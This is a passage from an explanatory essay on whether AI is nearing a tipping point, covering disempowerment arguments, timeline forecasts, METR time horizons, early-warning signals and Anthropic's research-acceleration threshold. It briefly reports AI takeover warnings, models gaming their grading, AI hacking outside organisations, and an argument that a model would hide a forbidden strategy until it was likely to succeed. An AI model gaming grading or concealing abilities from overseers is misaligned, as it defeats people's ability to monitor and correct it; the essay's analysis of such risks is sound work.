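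Regulation removes competitive pressure only where the regulator has authority. It also needs public support. Passengers understand why a pilot should be able to land without the autopilot, but few people care strongly whether an accountant can reconcile a ledger by hand.

### Gradual disempowerment

The broadest version of the argument is that people could lose the power to make such rules. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

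This would be harder to reverse than a loss of skill, because people would have to act through institutions that no longer depended on them. Changes in one area could also weaken resistance in another. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, would have less to fear from a strike.

Krook (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *When Autonomy Breaks*, even for AI that acts in people's best interests. As AI gets better at making decisions, people hand over more of them, until deciding for themselves seems illogical because the outcome would be worse. Institutions then begin to resist human decisions, and people lose the ability to make them. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well.

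One reply is that people do not need to be useful to keep power. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, own property and often get their way in politics. People could also use AI to represent them. A citizen with a capable AI agent might follow a planning dispute more closely than most citizens can today. The reply assumes that votes will still count and property rights will still be enforced. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that retired people live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and that this dependence helps protect everyone's rights.

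Krook also assumes that AI can judge which decisions lead to better outcomes. That is plausible for choosing a mortgage, but much less so for choosing a friend or a career, where part of the value lies in having made the choice. People can also take advice without giving up the decision, as most patients do with their doctors. The danger of giving it up is greater where an institution makes the AI's answer the default and asks people to justify departing from it. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software may be sued, while one who wrongly follows it may not be, so even doctors who trust their own judgment have a reason to defer to the software.

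A court can also end a conservatorship. The conservator's powers come from a judge, and the person under conservatorship can ask to have them back. People's ability to take powers back from AI would depend on someone outside the arrangement keeping the authority to end it and enough understanding to judge when they should.

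## Forecasts of when the threshold would be reached

Rules that keep people skilled and in charge are easier to make before a society depends on AI, so it matters how much time is left. Forecasters usually date definite events rather than the tipping point itself, which would be hard to observe. Some of their apparent disagreement comes from choosing different events.

### What forecasters are dating

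The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has forecast when AI will reach three levels of capability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an *automated coder*, AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the other two. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

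*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecast of when AGI will arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites another date from Metaculus, a public forecasting site that uses its own definition of AGI.

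In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic asked its staff and US adults about a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of an AI takeover.

| Event | Forecaster | Date made | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, separately | August 2026 | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
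| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI that automates all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AGI, by the institute's definition | Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| AGI, by Metaculus's definition | Metaculus users | September 2026 | Median of February 2033 |
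| AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Anthropic staff and US adults | August 2026 | 91% of responding staff expect it, and 39% of US adults |
| AI takeover | Christiano | November 2026 | "High risk" within three years |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still have no AI that outperforms nearly every lawyer or sales manager. The institute's experts gave, on average, a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, ten years before their median date for AGI. The tipping point hypothesis requires only AI that is good enough to take over whole tasks, so it could come true well before AGI as the panel defines it.

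### How the forecasts came about

The AI Futures Project extended several trends for its November forecast. The trend in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, reaches the superhuman level in July or September 2027, depending on how Lifland and colleagues treat uncertainty. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028.

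The group's full model, which includes AI's effect on research, gives a median of February 2027. The group based this date only on simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the figure it derives from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%, so the February date comes from a few unusual runs of a model that had not predicted the current speedup. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had missed it but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

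Most of these methods use figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group also wants companies to pause or slow their most advanced work, and an early date makes doing so more urgent. Its forecast assumes that companies do not deliberately slow down.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Most of them probably have less at stake in an early date than AI companies do. They answered before the summer's new models and METR's assessment, so some would presumably give earlier dates now.

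The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without it, the chance is only about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These dates are for when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it arrives.

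Anthropic's staff can see models that the public can't, but they also chose to work at a company whose value depends on AI progress. Newsroom America notes that the company has since sold shares to the public. The survey covers only staff who responded. Those staff and the US adults largely agreed on what AI could already do, so knowing more about current models probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

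Christiano gave no probability and did not explain how he judged the risk. Because a takeover would be so terrible, a listener could take "high risk" to mean 20% or 60%. People who think a takeover is likely are also more likely to make a career of trying to prevent it, though that does not make them wrong. Christiano's reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His warning therefore depends on people failing to control AI as well as on AI becoming more capable.

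### From 27 hours to a working year

METR's time horizons allow a more direct calculation. The best horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the wait for a longer horizon, in months, is

3.6 × log₂(target in hours / 27).

Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

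Both of the trend's main assumptions are open to doubt. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled only about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and progress could return to that pace. An employer would also want a success rate above 50%, which means a shorter horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*. That is a factor of about 5.5, which would reduce 27 hours to about 5.

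| Success rate | Doubling time | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 months | 9 months (September 2027) | 22 months (autumn 2028) |
| 50% | 7 months | 18 months (mid-2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 80% | 3.6 months | 18 months (mid-2028) | 31 months (mid-2029) |
| 80% | 7 months | 36 months (late 2029) | 61 months (late 2031) |

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes 80% reliability on month-long tasks as unlikely by the start of 2028. Even the fast trend reaches that level a few months after that date.

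An error in the starting horizon would shift the forecasts less than an error in the doubling time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 collection and estimated the rest, so the true horizon could be well above or below the published one. An error by a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would move the forecast dates by only about four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months would delay the forecast date for a horizon of one working year by 21 months.

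The calculation applies only to tasks that a program can score, like METR's. When METR's staff judged AI-designed evaluations, they found none useful, so the score was zero and there was no trend to extend. The forecast dates are later for messier work. OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal tasks, which Naam compared with the benchmarks, was about 12 minutes at 80% success, nearly ten doublings short of a working month. Closing that gap would take about three years at the fast pace and more than five and a half at the slow one.

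A working year may also be the wrong target. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people usually split very long projects into shorter tasks. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make steady progress on projects of any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it worked even fairly well, the important threshold would come long before agents reached a 2,000-hour horizon.

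For similar reasons, Lifland and colleagues prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speedup in August 2026 and a 20-fold speedup for an automated coder. If the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, it takes 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028. The forecast depends heavily on the present speedup, which nobody knows well. Starting from the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported in April gives September 2027, while starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, gives spring 2030.

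### Forecasts that were too cautious

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. By 5 March, Cotra considered her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

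METR's figure of 27 hours in November is much closer to the January forecast than to the March one. The comparison is imperfect because METR used new and harder tasks, and Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to measure such long horizons. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, one surprising model may have moved the forecast too far.

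Other forecasts more clearly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters surveyed by the institute expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes.

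In mathematics, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That averages 4 percentage points a year over fifteen years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, which he found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

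### Forecasts that were too early

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred. In its scenario, AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its figures for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75% with more data. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion about four months later than predicted, although its revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

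A graph published with the scenario showed a curve for the horizon at 80% success reaching four hours by the end of 2025. The best model had not reached that by May 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that the curve contained an error, and that progress roughly matched the trajectory their model should have shown.

The title of *AI 2027* also misled many readers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, but even the most likely year can have a low probability, and their median forecasts were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the team considered possible.

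Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers it unlikely to come true. It gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all but calls for more precise ones.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027. A median that moves two years in eight months is a poor basis for precise plans. In February, Lifland and colleagues had found AI's effect on research to be behind the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario, but they later calculated from METR's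 assessment that it was five months ahead.

### Why forecasters disagree

Much of the difference between forecasts comes from how much forecasters trust the trend to continue. In April 2026, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Reaching 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, and even at one doubling every seven months, that would happen by about September 2027. The median expert forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute was 2030. Many experts must therefore expect the trend to slow sharply, or doubt that AI will learn such long tasks as easily as it learned shorter ones.

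Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that trends are useful for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but mislead people about tasks it can't do at all. For example, in an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers needed programmers to write a procedure for every contingency, but deep learning soon removed that limit.

To forecast abilities that AI doesn't have yet, Ege Erdil starts from the human brain. AI developers already have about as much computing power as a brain uses, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one with at most about 10⁴⁵ computing operations. If people have used up to 10³⁰ in their search so far, 15 factors of ten remain, and a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of them. If the algorithm is equally likely to be found within each factor, the chance of finding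 it by 2030 is 3 in 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model. The resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 is a rough floor, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The estimate depends on weighting the factors equally, which is a guess.

People who have read the same evidence still disagree about forecasts, because they expect different bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks people are reacting too strongly (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, because more productive researchers can make better use of it. If they had twice as much as the usual trend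 would provide, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast.

Karthik Tadepalli also doubts the large speedups that staff report. He argues that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar tradeoff, the median respondent was willing to give up 40% of the team to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. This is a useful check on the polls at Anthropic, but it leaves out the speedup GPT-5.2 already provided, so the full effect of AI must be larger.

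Tadepalli objects more broadly that little can be inferred about other work from evidence about AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might still need data from hospitals or factories before AI could outperform people there, and collecting it could take years. Someone can therefore accept every figure in METR's assessment and still expect AI to automate all white-collar work much later than 2027.

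After AI gains a capability, organisations still need time to adopt it. On the fast trend, AI reaches a working-month horizon in September 2027. The software company that ordered double the output moved most of its coding to AI in about ten months, so a similarly eager firm might have reorganised around the new ability by mid-2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most institutions to take far longer, and they could be right even if AI capabilities arrive on the forecast dates.

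## How a tipping point could be recognised in advance

Some prominent people think the change has already come. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so in a July 2026 interview (Mullick, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era*), and Elon Musk made the same claim on X. Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and to AI solutions of open mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

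Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, called the idea "laughable". In his view, a singularity has to go beyond AGI, and AI has not even reached AGI. He and Miles Brundage, who now runs an institute for evaluating AI, had drawn up ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the best human experts. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

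Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blames the hacking on poor network security. He accepts that AI is slowly starting to improve AI, but says people have always used tools to make better tools, as programmers have since the first compilers. That is true, but a tipping point needs a loop in which each improvement leads to a larger one, and a compiler speeds up one part of programming only once.

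Altman was more measured than the headlines, calling progress gradual and saying he thought no single moment felt like the tipping point, according to 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Musk's record is also a reason for caution. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that in April 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk expected AI to be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027.

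### Every point on the curve looks like the turning point

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected more generally that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. People's impression that they have reached the critical moment is therefore no evidence that they have.

If AI ability doubles every year, the coming year will add as much as all earlier years put together, and ability ten years ago was about a thousandth of what it is now. Both comparisons would also have been true five years ago, and would still be true five years from now.

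This objection does not apply to evidence that would differ from one part of the curve to another. For instance, if each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential, and an observer can detect that without knowing where the curve leads. METR's estimated doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6 months, which is evidence of this kind. However, METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, and no scale of AI ability is known to have equal units.

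Experiments can also avoid the objection. They can test two things that a graph of AI ability cannot show, however steep it is. If researchers fall back to their old pace when they lose their AI tools, AI was driving the acceleration. If people cannot return to their old way of working without the tools, the change is hard to reverse.

Researchers can measure a feedback loop's strength while its effects are still small, which makes it easier to recognise early than an event that changes everything at once. Seth believes that people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight, and that may be true of an event of the second kind.

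### Slow recovery as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a warning that works even if nobody knows where the threshold is. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes the main candidate, *critical slowing down*. As a system approaches its tipping point, the forces that restore it after a small shock weaken, so it recovers more and more slowly.

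Suppose office staff normally hand 30% of their work to AI, and a busy week pushes the share to 40%. If the excess halves each week, the share falls to 35%, then 32.5%, and is soon back to normal. If the excess shrinks by only 10% each week, the share is still 39% after one week, and the excess takes between six and seven weeks to halve.

Slow recovery leaves two traces in the data. Each week's figure looks more like the last one, and the figures also swing more widely, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. The simplest model of this is

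x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + shock,

where x is the distance from normal and a is the correlation between successive values. The variance of x is

s² / (1 − a²),

where s² is the variance of the shocks. At a = 0.5 this comes to 1.33 s², and at a = 0.9 to 5.26 s². The variance has risen about fourfold although the shocks are no larger than before.

Scheffer and colleagues cite a study that found such slowing before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. The method is attractive because it requires no detailed model of the system, only a long series of measurements and conditions that change slowly.

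### Why AI may give no such warning

AI offers neither. With 20 readings and a true correlation of 0.5, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so an analyst could not tell a stable system from one about to tip. Estimating the correlation to within 0.1 takes about 300 readings, or 25 years of monthly readings.

The theory assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the time the system needs to recover, but an office that takes two months to recover from a shock may get a new AI model before it has done so. A steady rise also makes successive values similar, even when recovery has not slowed. For example, if the share of delegated work rises from 30% to 32%, 34% and 36%, each figure is close to the last. An analyst can subtract the trend first, but the result then depends on how they estimate the trend.

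A large enough random shock can also tip a system that still recovers quickly from smaller ones. The third house sale in Schelling's neighbourhood may have been such a shock. In *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010), Ditlevsen and Johnsen studied an ice-core record of abrupt warmings during the last ice age and concluded that random fluctuations had probably set them off, which would make them very hard to predict. An AI model that suddenly gained a missing ability, such as long-term memory, could similarly tip a profession that had seemed stable.

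AI systems might also refrain from using abilities they have. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a model able to foresee the consequences of being caught would attempt a forbidden strategy only once it was likely to work. Its behaviour could then change long after it gained the ability, without any failed attempts that would have alerted people. Anthropic's risk report, published in August 2026, lists sudden changes in capability and behaviour with scale among its limitations.

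### Indicators for each mechanism

Without a general warning sign, observers have to watch each feedback separately. A *leading indicator* is a measurement that changes before the event it is meant to warn of. The three below are proposals rather than established tests, and each could change for a reason unrelated to a tipping point, which observers would have to rule out.

| Mechanism | What to measure | Signal | False alarm |
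|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Share of AI's work that people accept unchecked | Keeps rising in many firms, even where mistakes are costly | Better automatic tests have made human checks unnecessary |
| AI research | Pace of progress after allowing for staff and computing power | Keeps rising over several generations of models | One unusually large training run, or a company catching up |
| Loss of skill | How well people work when AI is withdrawn | Gets worse from test to test and does not recover with practice | People are briefly out of practice, or the later test was harder |

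The share of AI's work that people review is a better indicator of unchecked delegation than the amount of work AI does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. That figure would cause little concern if engineers read all of the code carefully. But Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's August report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews.

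When people review a smaller share of AI's work, checking may have got worse, or reviewers may have stopped looking because there was little to find. A firm can find out which by planting known mistakes in the work. If people and automatic tests together caught nine out of ten last year and catch five out of ten now, checking has got worse, regardless of how much review is recorded.

Firms can test for lost skill by switching AI off for a day every few months and recording how much work people complete and how many errors they make. Such drills also provide data that is otherwise scarce, because the firm creates the outage and knows exactly when it happened. But the results can be compared only if the work stays much the same from one drill to the next, and people who know the date may prepare for it.

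Mollick recommended a simpler method, the *impossibility list*, in One Useful Thing. A person or organisation lists tasks that AI almost can do but cannot yet, and tries them again on every new model. One of his examples in 2024 was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery for a reader to solve. The method suits delegation well because accountants would list their own tasks, and a public benchmark might include none of them. Users learn that a model has crossed a threshold soon after it happens, which gives a firm some time before its competitors reorganise but no warning before the model arrives.

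In his 1993 essay on the singularity, Vernor Vinge described symptoms that would appear across society. Automation would replace people in increasingly high-level work, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite, and ideas would spread ever faster until even radical ones quickly became commonplace. The first symptom is recognisable in programming. Vinge set no numerical threshold for either symptom, so almost any year since 1993 could qualify. He also expected the event that set off the singularity to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

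### Signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used economic statistics to test whether growth was about to accelerate sharply because computers could replace other inputs. If so, productivity growth should speed up, for example, and capital (which includes computers and software) should take a growing share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, and the trends that did fit were slow enough to put a singularity many decades off. His data predate ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about current AI, but the tests still make sense.

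Capital's share of national income is informative because it depends on how easily capital replaces labour. Suppose that share is 40% and capital per worker grows tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, so that machines replace people fairly easily, capital's share rises to about 51%. If the elasticity is 0.8, the share falls to about 27%, because labour has become the scarce input. A sustained rise in capital's share would therefore be a sign that labour was ceasing to hold growth back.

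Capital's share of income can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher rents or weaker competition. AI affects it only after firms have bought the machines and reorganised around them, so it is more useful for confirming a change than for predicting one.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked for faster-moving signs in benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. Anthropic's new Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months on the company's version of the capability index, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's version.

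Revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to manipulate, but he noticed that this acceleration could be an illusion. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue increased.

The combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even when each company grows at a constant rate. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

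If AI workers become more valuable, companies should bid up the price of the chips that run them. Computing power normally gets about 30% cheaper each year, but its rental price rose 30% over four months. Todd estimated that a chip renting for about $2 an hour could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so the price could rise much further. But a temporary chip shortage would also raise prices, and at first the two causes would be hard to tell apart.

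Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or trained one unusually large model. AI's help to researchers seemed too small to be the cause. Staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but Todd thought a 1.6-fold gain was more likely, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

He also named in advance what would change his mind, including Mythos reaching a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success. METR then measured about three hours. By that test nothing unusual had happened, but METR concluded in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. Both results can be right, because one model's time horizon is a noisy measurement of the trend, which METR judged from many models and from internal evidence. But anyone relying on this indicator alone would have been reassured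 too soon.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has written down a warning sign for the research loop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a threshold that the company can reach in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

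1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research.
2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and better methods make it three times as effective, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would raise the year's gain to 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, better methods would have to contribute the other 27-fold, as much as they normally would in three years.

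Anthropic regards this doubling as a "potential early warning", according to a passage of the August report that Mowshowitz quotes. It most wants to avoid compounding progress that brings a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If the normal gain is ninefold a year, as in the policy's example, a thousandfold gain in a year is only slightly more than three times the normal pace. The warning comes at twice the normal pace, so it is not far below the start of the dangerous range.

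In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because Anthropic's models already scored too close to full marks on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be informative. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

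Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered its models up to 15 July. The company kept the risk at "low", though with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's commentary, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. For evidence on whether AI could replace its researchers, Anthropic used CoBench, in which a model has to diagnose real problems from the company's past work. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, and a newer model intended only for internal use scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, so the newer model had closed about a quarter of the gap. On Anthropic's capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos Preview, or about one month of progress.

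The public report put the acceleration from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa quotes the private version as calling it plausible that the company's overall acceleration exceeded twofold, although Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR read both versions and published its review on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That week, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows the company has already crossed it.

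These positions are closer than they sound. METR's estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 2. The second condition is easier to meet, because it requires only that AI's contribution be plausible. A sharp threshold is useful for deciding in advance when to act, but here the uncertainty is far larger than the gap between the estimate and the threshold. Anthropic could have addressed this by acting when the estimate came close to 2, and its policy acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

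The warning also came late. METR's review came almost four months after 15 July, about as long as the best time horizon took to double.

Crossing the threshold would not make Anthropic stop. By then, the company plans to have completed ambitious security projects, to be logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems, and to be publishing risk reports that an outside expert reviews. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone, because a less careful rival could then set the pace of development. Mowshowitz expects that AI companies would change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He would prefer them to keep to the original threshold, because deciding in advance is meant to guard against excuses made under pressure.

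### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity* to measure ability.

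Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive words before each is revealed, the geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

Next-token prediction has advantages as a measure of progress towards a tipping point. Researchers can test it on any new text, so they don't run out of questions, and models can't reach a perfect score as they can on a benchmark. But using it to compare models with people is awkward. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse than even small models of the time. AI therefore surpassed people on this measure years ago,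 when it could do very little of their work.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

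The first and third objections are connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit would have a strong incentive to improve its models that way. Regulators who watched only perplexity would then miss the improvement, because perplexity would stay the same.

Companies normally want a high score on a test, but under a perplexity limit they would want their models to look weaker than they were. A company could game the test by training a model to predict the text badly while leaving its other abilities intact. Regulators could make this harder by choosing the text in secret. They could deal with the other objections by combining perplexity with tests of agents, but they would then need the difficult agent tests that perplexity was supposed to replace.

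### Saturated tests, private evidence and late recognition

There tend to be too few difficult tests for the strongest models, which are the ones most likely to be near a threshold. When METR tried to measure Mythos, only five of its 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reports. With five tasks, one extra success raises the score in that range by 20 percentage points, so METR declined to give precise estimates there. It has since built harder tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still found in November that capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

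Much of the best evidence is also private. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and its strongest models may never be released. The public record can therefore be misleading, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's acceleration could look like a single jump if the unreleased models are left out. Outside researchers could follow events much more closely if companies published the date when most of their employees began using each model. METR had those dates for Anthropic, and Brinsa considers them among the most useful facts in METR's assessment.

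Even people with good access tend to recognise a change late. Anthropic's faster progress began around October 2025, and METR's assessment of it appeared thirteen months later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because one good model could be a lucky exception or the start of a new trend, and observers can't tell which until later models appear.

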